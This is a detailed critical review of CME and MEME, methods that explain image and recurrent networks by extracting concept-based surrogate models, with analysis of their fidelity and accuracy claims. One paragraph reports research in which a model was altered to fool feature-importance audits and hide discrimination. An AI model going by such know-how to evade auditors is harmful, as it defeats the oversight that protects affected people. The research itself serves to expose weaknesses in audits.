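# Concept-based model extraction by Mateja Jamnik, Dmitry Kazhdan and colleagues (CME and MEME)

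## Explaining a trained network through concepts

Concept-based model extraction is a way of explaining a trained neural network by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Every output of the simpler model follows from concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the shape of an object. Each concept has two or more possible values; shape, for instance, might be square, ellipse or heart. The method is post-hoc, meaning that it is applied after training and leaves the network unchanged.

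Mateja Jamnik, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, worked on this approach with her doctoral students Dmitry Kazhdan and Botty Dimanov and several colleagues. *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) applied it to networks that classify images. *MEME* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) then adapted it to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as a patient's hourly measurements. MEME uses "concept" in a different sense, to mean a named region of the network's hidden states. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compares concept-based methods with disentanglement learning, a separate tradition that trains generative models to recover the factors behind the data.

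### Hidden activations

A neural network computes its output in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, which for a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each later layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights learned during training, to produce a new list. The numbers in the inner layers are the network's hidden activations for that input. A recurrent network also carries a list of activations, called its hidden state, from one step of the input sequence to the next.

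Nobody assigns meanings such as "red head" to a network's individual activations. However, layers closer to the output tend to carry higher-level information, and inputs that share high-level features tend to have similar activations there. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues go further in the slides of a talk on CME, stating that ordinary image networks learn the relevant concepts without being trained to. A researcher can recover the concepts from a network's activations if this is true of that network, which has to be checked case by case.

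### The case against scoring pixels

The most widely used explanations in 2020 relied on feature importance methods, also known as saliency methods, rather than concepts. These methods score each part of the input for its influence on the output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map laid over the picture. In the CME paper, Kazhdan and colleagues object that the scores are fragile, since small changes to the input or to the network's parameters can alter them. They add that in experiments with human subjects, the scores did not necessarily improve people's understanding of a model, their trust in it or their ability to correct its mistakes. The slides also list confirmation bias as a problem, since a viewer may find in the heat map only what she already believed.

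Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that certain saliency methods give results that depend neither on the model nor on the process that generated the data. They compared these methods to edge detection, which traces outlines without any training. A heat map that follows the outline of a bird looks convincing, but an edge detector would produce much the same thing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, added that even a correct map shows only where the relevant information lies in the image, not how the network uses it. In her illustration, the map of evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it contains a transverse flute.

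In *You shouldn't trust me* (2020), Dimanov, Umang Bhatt, Jamnik and Adrian Weller modified a trained model to manipulate the output of many popular feature importance methods, with little change in the model's accuracy. They showed that such a modification can hide a model's discriminatory use of a sensitive feature, so an auditor who looked only at the importance scores could pass a model that still discriminates. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2020), Dimanov concluded that regulators and auditors should not use feature importance to measure or enforce standards of fairness.

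This attack requires someone who can alter the model and wants to deceive. It shows that a low score for a sensitive feature is not enough on its own to clear a model, but not that the scores mislead for a model trained in the ordinary way. It is also not direct evidence for using concepts. The CME experiments use networks that had not been tampered with, and how well an extracted model would expose a network altered to fool it remains an open question.

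The dispute over heat maps has also since become more complicated. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes a benchmark that removed the highest-scoring features and retrained the model. Several methods did hardly better on it than a random ranking. It also reports that later researchers found that overwriting features with a fixed value can itself distort the result, so a poor result may reflect the test's design as well as the method.

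### Extracted models and how to judge them

An extracted model, or surrogate, is a simpler model trained to reproduce the outputs of an existing network. Researchers can compare the two in several ways, and much of the argument about CME and MEME depends on distinguishing between these comparisons.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted model gives the same output as the network. The task accuracy of either model is the share of inputs it answers correctly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation the network performs. Unlike fidelity and task accuracy, it is not a simple count, because it concerns what happens inside the network.

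Suppose a network sorts ten bird photographs into woodpeckers and other birds. It responds only to tree bark in the background, but its users don't know this. A researcher extracts a model with a single rule, which outputs "woodpecker" if the bird has red on its head.

| Photographs | Truly a woodpecker | Bark present, so network outputs "woodpecker" | Red on head, so extracted model outputs "woodpecker" |
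|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | yes |
| 7 to 10 | no | no | no |

The network misclassifies photographs 5 and 6, so its task accuracy is 80%. The extracted model misclassifies 4, 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 70%. The two differ only on photograph 4, so fidelity is 90%. Yet the explanation is unfaithful, because the network does not use head colour. The researcher could discover this by moving a red-headed woodpecker from a tree trunk to open sky, which would change the network's output but not the extracted model's. If the two had differed only on photograph 5 instead, fidelity would still be 90%, but the extracted model's task accuracy would be 90%, higher than the network's 80%.

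Rudin makes the same point with criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data she discusses, but do not explicitly use race. An extracted model could therefore match their predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the original model explicitly used race. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She prefers to call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations, and recommends using models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions.

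In its strict form, her argument is that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model, so every simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider an all-or-nothing standard potentially unrealistic and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A simplified model may then still be useful, but someone has to measure how faithful it is, and high fidelity alone does not show that it is faithful. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a typical approach is to apply the same feature attribution method to both models and count how many of the top-ranked features they share. This takes little computation, but it raises the same doubts about feature importance that led people to concepts.

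More recent work shows that these measures can differ in practice. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that followed a network closely but predicted the real quantity worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on yes/no reading questions. They measured agreement between pairs of models by squared correlation, where 1 is perfect. The median was 0.72 for the models' relative confidence in the two answers, but only 0.45 for the effect of deleting individual sentences from the prompt. This suggests that agreement on outputs is weak evidence of agreement on reasons, though the result applies to extracted models only by analogy, because nobody had trained these models to imitate one another.

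### The two lines of work that CME joins

Model extraction is much older than CME. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have approximated neural networks with sets of rules and with decision trees, which reach an output through a series of simple tests. A person can read these models from start to finish, but Kazhdan and colleagues point out that they use the same inputs as the original network. This may be acceptable for a table of patient data, since a doctor can understand a test such as "age over 60". But if the inputs are images of birds, the tree tests the brightness of individual pixels, which doesn't teach a reader anything about birds even if they can follow every branch.

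Concept-based methods explain a network's decisions in terms people understand. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, an early and influential method of this kind. The user specifies a concept after training by supplying examples of it, and can then ask about the network's decisions in terms of that concept, even if the network's builders never considered it.

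Kazhdan and colleagues identified three limits in the concept-based methods that existed before CME. Most handled only yes/no concepts, so a researcher had to split "shape" into "is a square", "is a circle" and so on. This adds work and allows a single image to count as both a square and a circle. The methods also typically used only one layer of the network, although simple properties may be easier to find in early layers and complex ones in late layers. Finally, they usually gave the user a list of concepts ranked by importance, which doesn't show how the concepts combine. For example, the list "shape, size" fits both a network that accepts only images that are large and heart-shaped and a network that accepts any image that is large or heart-shaped.

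CME combines the two lines of work by predicting concepts from the network's hidden activations, then fitting a readable model, such as a decision tree, from those concepts to the network's outputs. Kazhdan and colleagues call a network *f* concept-decomposable if there is a function *p* from inputs to concepts and a function *q* from concepts to outputs such that *f(x)* ≈ *q(p(x))* for inputs *x*. This definition concerns fidelity, meaning how closely the outputs match, so a network can satisfy it without performing those two steps internally.

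### Concept bottleneck models

A more direct approach is to build a network that works through concepts from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by taking an ordinary network, resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and adding a term to the training objective that penalises each unit for departing from the true value of its concept. The layers after this bottleneck receive only its output. One can train the parts before and after the bottleneck independently, sequentially or jointly. Joint training uses a weight to set how much the concepts count relative to the final answer.

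Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 yes/no attributes. On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than a standard network (a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3). On the birds it did somewhat worse, misclassifying 19.9% of photographs against the standard network's 17.5%, and the versions trained in separate stages misclassified about 24%. A user can also overwrite a mistaken concept and see the final answer change. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error to about 0.3.

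A concept bottleneck model needs concept annotations for all of its training data. Each annotation is a label giving the true value of one concept for one input. Labeling every attribute of every bird photograph separately would take about 1.3 million labels. (Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same values to reduce noise in their labels.) For x-rays, the annotator must be a radiologist. Concept annotations can reduce the amount of training data needed, however. On the x-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. Someone also has to know in advance which concepts matter. Kazhdan and colleagues note in the 2021 comparison that if the task depends on anything outside the list, the model either loses accuracy or encodes other information in the concept layer, which makes it unclear what the "concepts" contain.

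A more basic limit for explanation is that a bottleneck model is a new network, so training one reveals little about a network already in use. CME is meant to explain the existing network, with annotations for only part of the data and without retraining.

When Koh and colleagues tried this post-hoc approach, fitting linear predictors of the bird concepts to the activations of a standard network, the average concept error was about 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They also objected that even when a concept can be predicted from the activations, it is hard to change that concept alone inside a standard network, and therefore hard to test whether it affects the final output. In the woodpecker example, head colour might be perfectly predictable from the activations of a network whose output depends only on bark.

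### The papers and their authors

Kazhdan, Dimanov, Jamnik, Pietro Liò and Weller presented CME in October 2020 at a workshop of CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. The paper lists Kazhdan and Dimanov as equal contributors. Kazhdan, Jamnik and colleagues, but not Weller, presented MEME the same year at HAMLETS, a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The comparison with disentanglement followed in April 2021. Its authors included Jamnik, Weller and a new co-author, Helena Andres Terre.

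She also advised both doctoral theses that grew out of this work. Dimanov's, dated 30 December 2020 and co-advised by Weller and Liò, starts with the attack on feature importance and later presents CME as part of the remedy. Kazhdan's *Enhancing Interpretability*, dated 29 September 2023 and co-advised by Liò, presents CME and MEME as steps in extending concept-based explanation from images to sequences and then to graphs.

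Two follow-ups involved much of the same group. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) used predicted concepts to detect when new data differ from the training data and to rank concepts by how much they have shifted. In *GCI*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2023) studied networks that process graphs, such as molecules. They scored a person's interpretation of an extracted concept by the fraction of the concept's examples that match the interpretation.

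## How CME extracts concepts from image classifiers

CME tests whether a trained network *f* is concept-decomposable by building the functions *p* and *q* from that definition. The function *p* maps images to concept values, and *q* maps concept values to outputs. CME requires the network, its training data and concept annotations for some of that data.

### The algorithm

The first stage builds *p*. Kazhdan and colleagues run the training inputs through the network and record the hidden activations at every layer. For each layer and each concept, they train a small classifier that predicts the concept's value from that layer's activations. Six layers and five concepts therefore require 30 classifiers. For each concept, they keep only the classifier with the lowest error rate. To process a new image, *p* runs it through the network, uses the kept classifiers to predict each concept's value,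 and returns the list of values.

The classifiers can also learn from inputs that have no annotations. For simple shapes, Kazhdan and colleagues used label spreading, an algorithm that passes each annotation on to unannotated inputs with similar activations. If a layer produces similar activations for all squares, a few annotated squares are enough to label the rest. For bird photographs, they got better results from logistic regression, which learns only from the annotated inputs. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability.

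The choice of layer also depends on the annotated inputs. A later code library that includes CME, *concept based xai* (Kazhdan, 2022), sets aside 15% of them to compare the layers. With 100 annotated inputs, the comparison uses only 15. A single mistake changes a layer's measured accuracy by almost seven percentage points, so several layers can easily tie. In a tie, the library keeps the earliest layer. The 2020 experiments may have used a different split.

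In the second stage, Kazhdan and colleagues build *q*. They apply *p* to the whole training set, pair each list of predicted concepts with the network's output, and train a decision tree or a logistic regression on the pairs. Because *q* learns from predicted concepts rather than true ones, it can compensate for consistent mistakes in *p*. This improves its fidelity to the network but can mislead someone reading its rules. For example, if *p* often mistakes small hearts for ellipses, a rule in *q* about ellipses also applies to those hearts.

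### What CME adds to Net2Vec

Kazhdan and colleagues compared CME with an adapted version of Net2Vec, a method for studying how image networks encode concepts. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found that most concepts are represented by a combination of filters, which are pattern detectors that the network applies at every position in the image. To predict whether a concept is present in an image, they averaged each filter's activations over all positions and fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

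Like most earlier concept-based methods, Net2Vec handles only yes/no concepts. To predict shape, which has three possible values, the adapted version of Net2Vec makes a separate yes/no prediction for each value and picks the most likely one. CME instead trains one classifier to choose among all three.

Net2Vec also reads every concept from the same layer and has no procedure for choosing that layer. Kazhdan and colleagues ran Net2Vec on the best convolutional layer (a layer made of filters), which was the last one in each network. CME can use a different layer for each concept, including the dense layers, which come after the filters and combine information from the whole image.

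Net2Vec's averaging also discards the positions where a filter responded, and only CME used label spreading on the simple shapes. The methods differed in all these ways at once, so the experiments do not show how much CME's multi-valued concepts or its use of several layers contributed.

### Results on simple shapes

dSprites is a set of computer-generated images, each showing one white shape on a black background. The full set contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, for a total of 737,280 images. Kazhdan and colleagues kept every fifth rotation and every second position, which left 3 × 6 × 8 × 16 × 16 = 36,864.

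They trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the combination of shape and size, which has 18 possible values. Both reached 100% task accuracy. They gave CME concept annotations for 100 randomly chosen images, about 0.3% of the total. The extracted models had 100% fidelity for the shape network and 99.3% for the shape-and-size network, compared with 24.5% and 38.3% for Net2Vec. The decision tree extracted from the shape network tests the shape and outputs the matching class.

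The Net2Vec score for shape is suspiciously low. The three shapes are equally common, so a model that always answered "square" would score about 33%. Net2Vec scored lower than that on the easier task, yet well above the chance level of 5.6% on the harder one. The last convolutional layer must contain the information about shape, because the dense layers receive only its output and the network makes no mistakes. The low score therefore suggests a poor method of reading that layer or a faulty baseline setup, so it is not a good measure of CME's advantage.

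The test is also easy for CME. In both tasks, the class label determines the relevant concepts. For example, every image in the class "large heart" shows a large heart. A network that classifies perfectly must separate the classes by its final layer, so a classifier applied to the late layers can recover shape and size from the network's predicted class. This would work for any perfectly accurate network, however it reached its answers. CME predicted the irrelevant concepts, such as position, much less well.

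The experiment is still a useful check, because the researchers knew which concepts the networks had to distinguish and CME found those concepts using few annotations. It provides little evidence about networks whose concepts cannot be determined from their outputs.

### Results on bird photographs

The second test used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used to test their bottleneck models. Kazhdan and colleagues explained a standard image network, Inception-v3, that identified the correct species in 82.7% of test photographs. They used the same 112 concepts as Koh and colleagues.

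All these concepts are yes/no attributes. Wing colour, for example, becomes separate attributes for red wings, brown wings and so on, as Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, which Jamnik and Weller co-wrote. The bird experiment therefore did not test whether CME can handle concepts with several values.

It also needed far more annotation than dSprites. CME received 15 annotated photographs for each of the 200 species, or 3,000 in total. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the official training set at 5,994 photographs, so CME used annotations for about half of it. Koh and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training set for validation, which would raise the share to about 63%.

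The table compares the extracted models with a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that Koh and colleagues trained in two separate stages. F1 combines the share of predicted attributes that are actually present with the share of present attributes that the model finds.

| | CME | Net2Vec | CBM | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average concept F1 | 86.3% | 85.9% | 92% | – |
| Fidelity to the original network | 74.4% | 73.8% | 77.5% | – |
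| Task accuracy | 70.8% | 69.8% | 75.7% | 82.7% |

CME's lead over Net2Vec is smaller than the variation between runs. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that Net2Vec did well here because the concepts were already yes/no and the last convolutional layer of such a deep network carries high-level information. The choice of layer may still matter, because Koh and colleagues obtained an F1 of only 77% when they read the concepts from the fully connected layer of their own standard network.

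The CBM's fidelity is more surprising, because it agreed with the original network slightly more often than CME's extracted model did, even though it wasn't trained to imitate that network. Two models that are both usually right will often agree, even if they work differently internally. With task accuracies of 82.7% and 70.8%, the network and CME's model must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 53.5% of the photographs.

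### Misprediction overlap

An average score across concepts doesn't show whether a model's mistakes fall on the same images or different ones. Suppose a model predicts shape and size with 90% accuracy each, and the task requires both. The model gets both concepts right on 90% of images if the mistakes fall on the same images, but on only 80% if they fall on different ones, and task accuracy is then unlikely to exceed 80%. The difference can be much larger with more concepts.

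Kazhdan and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called misprediction overlap (MPO). For any number *m*:

MPO(*m*) = test images with at least *m* wrong concepts ÷ all test images

In the example, if the mistakes coincide, MPO(1) and MPO(2) are both 10%. If they do not, MPO(1) is 20% and MPO(2) is zero. On the birds, CME's MPO(4) was 25%, meaning that it got at least four of the 112 concepts wrong in a quarter of the photographs. The CBM did better than CME, and Net2Vec did about the same.

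MPO describes the distribution of mistakes better than an average does, but it doesn't set a firm limit on task accuracy for the birds. The 80% ceiling in the example holds because both concepts are necessary, but many of the 112 bird attributes are redundant, so a model can get several wrong and still identify the species. MPO also counts every concept equally unless the researcher specifies which ones matter, and Kazhdan and colleagues treated all the bird attributes as relevant.

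### Supplying the true concepts

Kazhdan and colleagues next asked how accurate the extracted model would be if it predicted the important concepts perfectly. They trained a logistic regression to predict the species from the true values of all 112 concepts, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test photographs. They ranked the concepts by the size of their weights in this regression and found that the top 32 were enough for over 96% accuracy.

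They then replaced the most important of CME's predicted concepts, up to all 32, with their true values in both the training and the test data, and trained a new *q* each time. Task accuracy rose to over 96%. Doing the same for the CBM also raised its accuracy.

In what Kazhdan and colleagues call a concept intervention, they replace the inputs to *q* and retrain *q* on them. This changes nothing inside the original network, so it cannot show whether the network's output would change if its internal representation of a concept changed.

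The results also depend on where the "true" values come from. Kazhdan and colleagues used the labels that Koh and colleagues had prepared, which are identical for all birds of a species. Koh and colleagues had set them by majority vote, because each photograph's original annotations came from a single crowdworker and were noisy. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", every crow received that label, even if its wings were out of view.

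Supplying these values comes close to supplying the species. Eight yes/no attributes can in principle distinguish 256 species, so it is not surprising that 32 well-chosen ones are enough for 200. When Shin and colleagues gave a bottleneck model the true values of all the concepts, its species classification error fell to 0%. Koh and colleagues had warned that intervention results on this dataset are optimistic because they rely on the assumption that birds of one species always share the same concept values.

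The labels can contradict the photograph. For example, the black tern has black underparts in most of the photographs but white ones in some, and the terns with white underparts still get the majority label, black. Shin and colleagues found that the model identified these birds correctly when it predicted black underparts, and that correcting the colour to white could make it name the wrong species.

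Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much the majority vote matters. The species-level labels agreed with the original annotations on about 82% of image–concept pairs. When they trained classifiers to predict the species from the original annotations of each photograph, the best was 37.5% accurate. Those annotations contain mistakes, so perfect descriptions of each bird might give higher accuracy. But the contrast with 96.4% suggests that most of the intervention's benefit came from how the labels were made.

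### Does the network rely on other information?

CME had low fidelity and the CBM had low accuracy, so Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network relies on information outside the concepts and is not concept-decomposable.

With species-level labels, the network is instead perfectly concept-decomposable by their own definition, provided that no two species share the same list of 112 values. The 0% error found by Shin and colleagues implies that none do. Let *p* look up the values for the species that the network outputs in a table, and let *q* look up the species that has those values. Then *q(p(x))* equals *f(x)* for every photograph. This pair of functions is useless as an explanation, since the concepts play no part in choosing the species. But its existence means that CME's 74.4% reflects the limits of the classifiers it used as well as the network.

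Kazhdan and colleagues are probably right in the ordinary sense of the claim. The network identifies 82.7% of the birds, and the attributes annotated in each photograph are enough to identify fewer than half as many. A network could also use the exact shade of a feather, the proportions of the body or the background. However, the evidence for the claim comes mainly from the later study of the annotations, not from CME's fidelity. It would have been useful to measure how often two copies of the network trained from different starting points agree. If they agreed on only 85% of the photographs, for example, some of CME's shortfall would be ordinary variation between models.

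The photographs on which CME agrees with the network are no easier to interpret. CME trains its concept classifiers on the activations of a network built to recognise species, using labels that depend only on the species. A classifier for "black wings" can therefore succeed by detecting crows. Saralajew and colleagues found a similar shortcut in models that compute each concept from small patches of the image. With species-level labels, the strongest response was near the correct body part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The models were often using the head to predict the colour of the wings or tail. With labels made for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Saralajew and colleagues did not test CME, but CME used the same kind of species-level labels and had access to activations that cover the whole bird.

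### Were the missing concepts impossible to learn?

True concept values improved both the CBM and CME. Kazhdan and colleagues take this to mean that the necessary information is "not learnable from the data", and that the problem is probably the data rather than the network's design or training. They reason that the CBM, which was trained directly on the concepts, represents an upper limit on what a model can learn about them.

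One trained model cannot establish such a limit, because a different model may do better. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck had already identified more birds correctly than the two-stage version that Kazhdan and colleagues used. Part of that advantage may come from extra information hidden in the joint model's concept scores, but its concept predictions were also slightly more accurate, with an error of 3.1% against 3.4%.

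A stronger counterexample is the original network, which predicts the right species for 82.7% of the test photographs. Looking up those species in the table gives all 112 concept values correctly, so at most 17.3% of photographs would have any wrong concept. CME gets at least four concepts wrong on 25%. Much of the information that CME failed to recover was therefore available from the network's output.

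The data is partly to blame. If a bird's legs are hidden, a model can only infer their colour from the species. This problem comes from labels that describe the typical bird instead of the bird in the picture, and it doesn't rule out a model learning to recognise leg colour when the legs are visible.

### The claimed gain of over 14%

Kazhdan and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy "can be improved by over 14%, using only 30% of the available concepts". The 30% is rounded from 32 of 112 concepts, or 29%. The reported averages, 82.7% and 96.4%, differ by 13.7 percentage points, so "over 14%" is slightly too high. The body of the paper has "up to 14%", which is correct after rounding.

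The larger problem is that the two accuracies are for different tasks. The network reaches 82.7% from the photograph alone. The extracted model reaches over 96% only when someone supplies the true values of 32 concepts for each test photograph, and those values almost identify the species. Kazhdan and colleagues did not build a network that classifies new photographs more accurately, and in their slides they say that CME cannot fine-tune or correct a model and leave this to future work. To support the claim, they would have had to retrain the network with the 32 concepts and test it without supplying any of them. The knee x-rays used by Koh and colleagues would have been a better dataset for this, because each x-ray has its own concept annotations.

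## How MEME turns a recurrent network into states and rules

At each step of a sequence, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state. Its output depends on the latest hidden state, so that state must contain anything the network retains from earlier steps.

MEME learns rules for moving between its concepts, the named regions of these hidden states. Unlike CME, it needs no concept annotations.

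### The algorithm

Kazhdan and colleagues run the training sequences through the network and record the hidden state of the recurrent layer closest to the output at every step. They group these states using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around central points, and treat each cluster as a concept.

A cluster is named after the most common class label among its members if that label's share is above 0.8, and "uncertain" otherwise. For example, a cluster of 1,000 hidden states is named "sick" if 850 of them have that label, but "uncertain" if only 700 do. The threshold of 0.8 is a value that worked well in practice.

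The next stage learns how the network moves between concepts. Each step of a training sequence provides the concept before the step, the new input and the concept after it. For each starting concept, Kazhdan and colleagues train a classifier, called a transition function, to predict the next concept from the new input. They tried decision trees and small neural networks for these classifiers.

Before training a classifier, MEME discards examples until each possible next concept is equally common. This stops the classifier from ignoring rare transitions, but it also makes them look more common than they are, so the extracted model may change concept too often.

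Finally, each concept maps to the majority label of its cluster. This includes "uncertain", however slim the majority. The extracted model is the tuple (*C*, *F_C*, *S*, *c_0*):

- *C* is the set of concepts.
- *F_C* is the set of transition functions, with one function *F_c* for each concept *c*.
- *S* maps each concept to an output label.
- *c_0* is the starting concept, whose cluster contains the network's initial hidden state.

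If the model is in concept *c* and receives input *x*, its next concept is *F_c(x)* and its output is *S(F_c(x))*. When a task needs only one answer for the whole sequence, the last output is the answer.

### A patient in three steps

One example in the paper follows an intensive-care patient through three sets of measurements. The model has the concepts "healthy", "uncertain" and "sick", and starts in "uncertain".

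| Input | Concept before | Function applied | Concept after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x_1* | uncertain | *F_uncertain* | uncertain |
| *x_2* | uncertain | *F_uncertain* | sick |
| *x_3* | sick | *F_sick* | sick |

In the paper's general diagram of the method, "uncertain" maps to the same output as "sick". With that mapping, this patient's output would be "sick" at all three steps, and only the concepts would show the change at the second step.

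To see why the second set of measurements led to "sick", a reader has to examine *F_uncertain*. If it is a decision tree, the reader can follow its branches. In this example it is a neural network, so Kazhdan and colleagues explain each move with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses that model to score the input's features.

### What clustering discards

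The extracted model records which cluster the hidden state is in, but not where in the cluster it is. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls for six hours while the hidden state drifts across the "uncertain" cluster, crossing into "sick" in the last hour. A second patient might have the same measurements in the sixth hour after five stable hours, and the network might keep that patient in "uncertain". The extracted model has to give both patients the same next concept, because its transition function uses only the current concept and the current input.

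Kazhdan and colleagues try to recover some of this history with a context window, which gives each transition function the previous *w* inputs as well as the current one. With 17 clinical variables and *w* = 2, for example, the function receives 51 values.

On the hospital task, the window raised the F1 score for agreement with the network by about 2% for neural transitions and made no significant difference for trees. On the simpler room task, it lowered the score by 1–2% for both. The main results therefore use no window. Even where it helps, the window restores only recent measurements, so the model loses any earlier information the network retains.

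### Results on room occupancy

Kazhdan and colleagues tested MEME on two yes/no tasks: predicting whether an office is occupied and predicting whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital.

| Task and transition type | Fidelity | Task accuracy | Accuracy of original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, trees | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| Room, neural networks | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Hospital, trees | 87.5% | 79.7% | 85.5% |
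| Hospital, neural networks | 91.7% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

For the room task, the network received 60-minute sequences of temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide readings, taken once a minute. Two clusters produced the concepts "empty" and "occupied". A third cluster only repeated one of these names, so the final model used two. The trees had a maximum depth of two, so each prediction required at most two tests.

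Light is the most important feature in the tree for "occupied", and low light indicates that the room is empty. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest this is because people switch on the lights when they come in.

The rule is plausible, but it is also the obvious rule to learn without the network. Candanedo and Feldheim (2015) collected the data and, in *Accurate occupancy detection of an office room*, trained simple models directly on the individual readings. A decision tree that used only light was 97.9% accurate on one test set and 99.3% on the other. Both figures are higher than the recurrent network's 96.1%, although the MEME experiments may have used a different test split. The MEME paper cites this study but does not compare the extracted models with any simple model trained directly on the inputs.

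This weakens the fidelity result, which may mostly reflect an easy task. On a yes/no task, two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If the network were 96.1% accurate on the same test sets, it could disagree with the light-only tree on at most about 6% of readings. That tree, trained without access to the network, would then have a fidelity of at least about 94%, close to the 95.9% that MEME achieved with trees.

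The clusters may not reveal much about the network either. Candanedo and Feldheim noted that k-means could probably identify occupancy from the raw readings of certain pairs of sensors.

### Results on hospital mortality

Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues built the hospital task from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2019). The network receives 17 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, from the first 48 hours of a stay. "Sick" means the patient died in hospital and "healthy" means the patient survived, so many "healthy" patients were seriously ill.

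With three clusters, the states were "healthy", "uncertain" and "sick". Using trees of depth three, the extracted model agreed with the network on 87.5% of patients, but it did worse on those for whom the network predicted death. It missed about 19% of them, compared with 7% for the version with neural transitions.

These figures apply only to patients about whom the network was confident, meaning that its output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Kazhdan and colleagues wanted to capture the network's typical behaviour and left the other cases to future work. But a doctor is most likely to want an explanation when the network is unsure, and fidelity on those patients could be much lower.

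The extracted models also receive less information than the network. For each clinical variable, the network has an extra input indicating whether the value was measured or filled in. Kazhdan and colleagues left these inputs out of the extracted models because doing so made them easier to read and slightly improved their performance. But doctors often order a test because they are worried about a patient, so the network could use the fact that a test was done as a warning sign, and the extracted models could not show this.

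The paper again does not compare MEME with a simple model trained directly on the inputs. Harutyunyan and colleagues had already compared linear models with six versions of the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The LSTMs scored higher, but for predicting mortality the advantage was statistically significant for only three of the six. These results suggest that a linear model would have been competitive with MEME, but they do not show how the two would have compared, because Harutyunyan and colleagues used a different accuracy measure and did not filter by confidence.

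### The missing move from healthy to sick

The tree for "healthy" has only two possible results, "healthy" and "uncertain". Kazhdan and colleagues found that the network never moved directly from "healthy" to "sick". This finding describes the network's behaviour and does not by itself show that patients always pass through an intermediate stage before they deteriorate.

The geometry of the hidden states is a simpler explanation. If the "uncertain" cluster lies between the other two and the hidden state changes only a little each hour, the network has to pass through "uncertain" to reach "sick". The network was also trained to answer only at the end of the 48 hours, so its earlier hidden states need not track the patient's condition at the time.

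The absence of a direct move from "healthy" to "sick" also depends on the data. A transition function cannot predict a move missing from its training examples, so the extracted model would never make this one, even for a patient whose condition collapsed within an hour. A researcher could test whether the network has the same limit by feeding it an artificial record of such a patient.

### Concepts named after the answers

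MEME's concept names mostly restate the task's outputs. In the room experiment, the concepts are just the two possible outputs, and in the hospital experiment the only addition is "uncertain". Saying that the network predicts death because it is in the "sick" state explains little, so the explanation has to come from the transition functions.

More clusters might reveal more specific concepts. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that two "sick" clusters could represent different kinds of illness, and one of their diagrams illustrates this idea with clusters labelled "common cold", "respiratory condition" and "heart condition". But MEME names clusters after the class labels, so it could only call all three "sick".

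The transition functions are more informative as trees, but the neural versions have higher fidelity. On the hospital task, each neural function has almost 14,000 adjustable weights, far too many for a person to read. Kazhdan and colleagues explain these functions with LIME and with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. Both are feature importance methods, whose limitations the paper cites as a reason to use concepts. The scores may be easier to interpret here than for images, since they refer to quantities such as heart rate instead of pixels, but they do not show how the features combine.

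The reported fidelity for the hospital task also measures only agreement on final predictions. Kazhdan and colleagues did not report how often the extracted model and the network were in the same concept at each hour, so the model could give the right final answer while moving from "uncertain" to "sick" at the wrong time.

### Earlier automaton extraction

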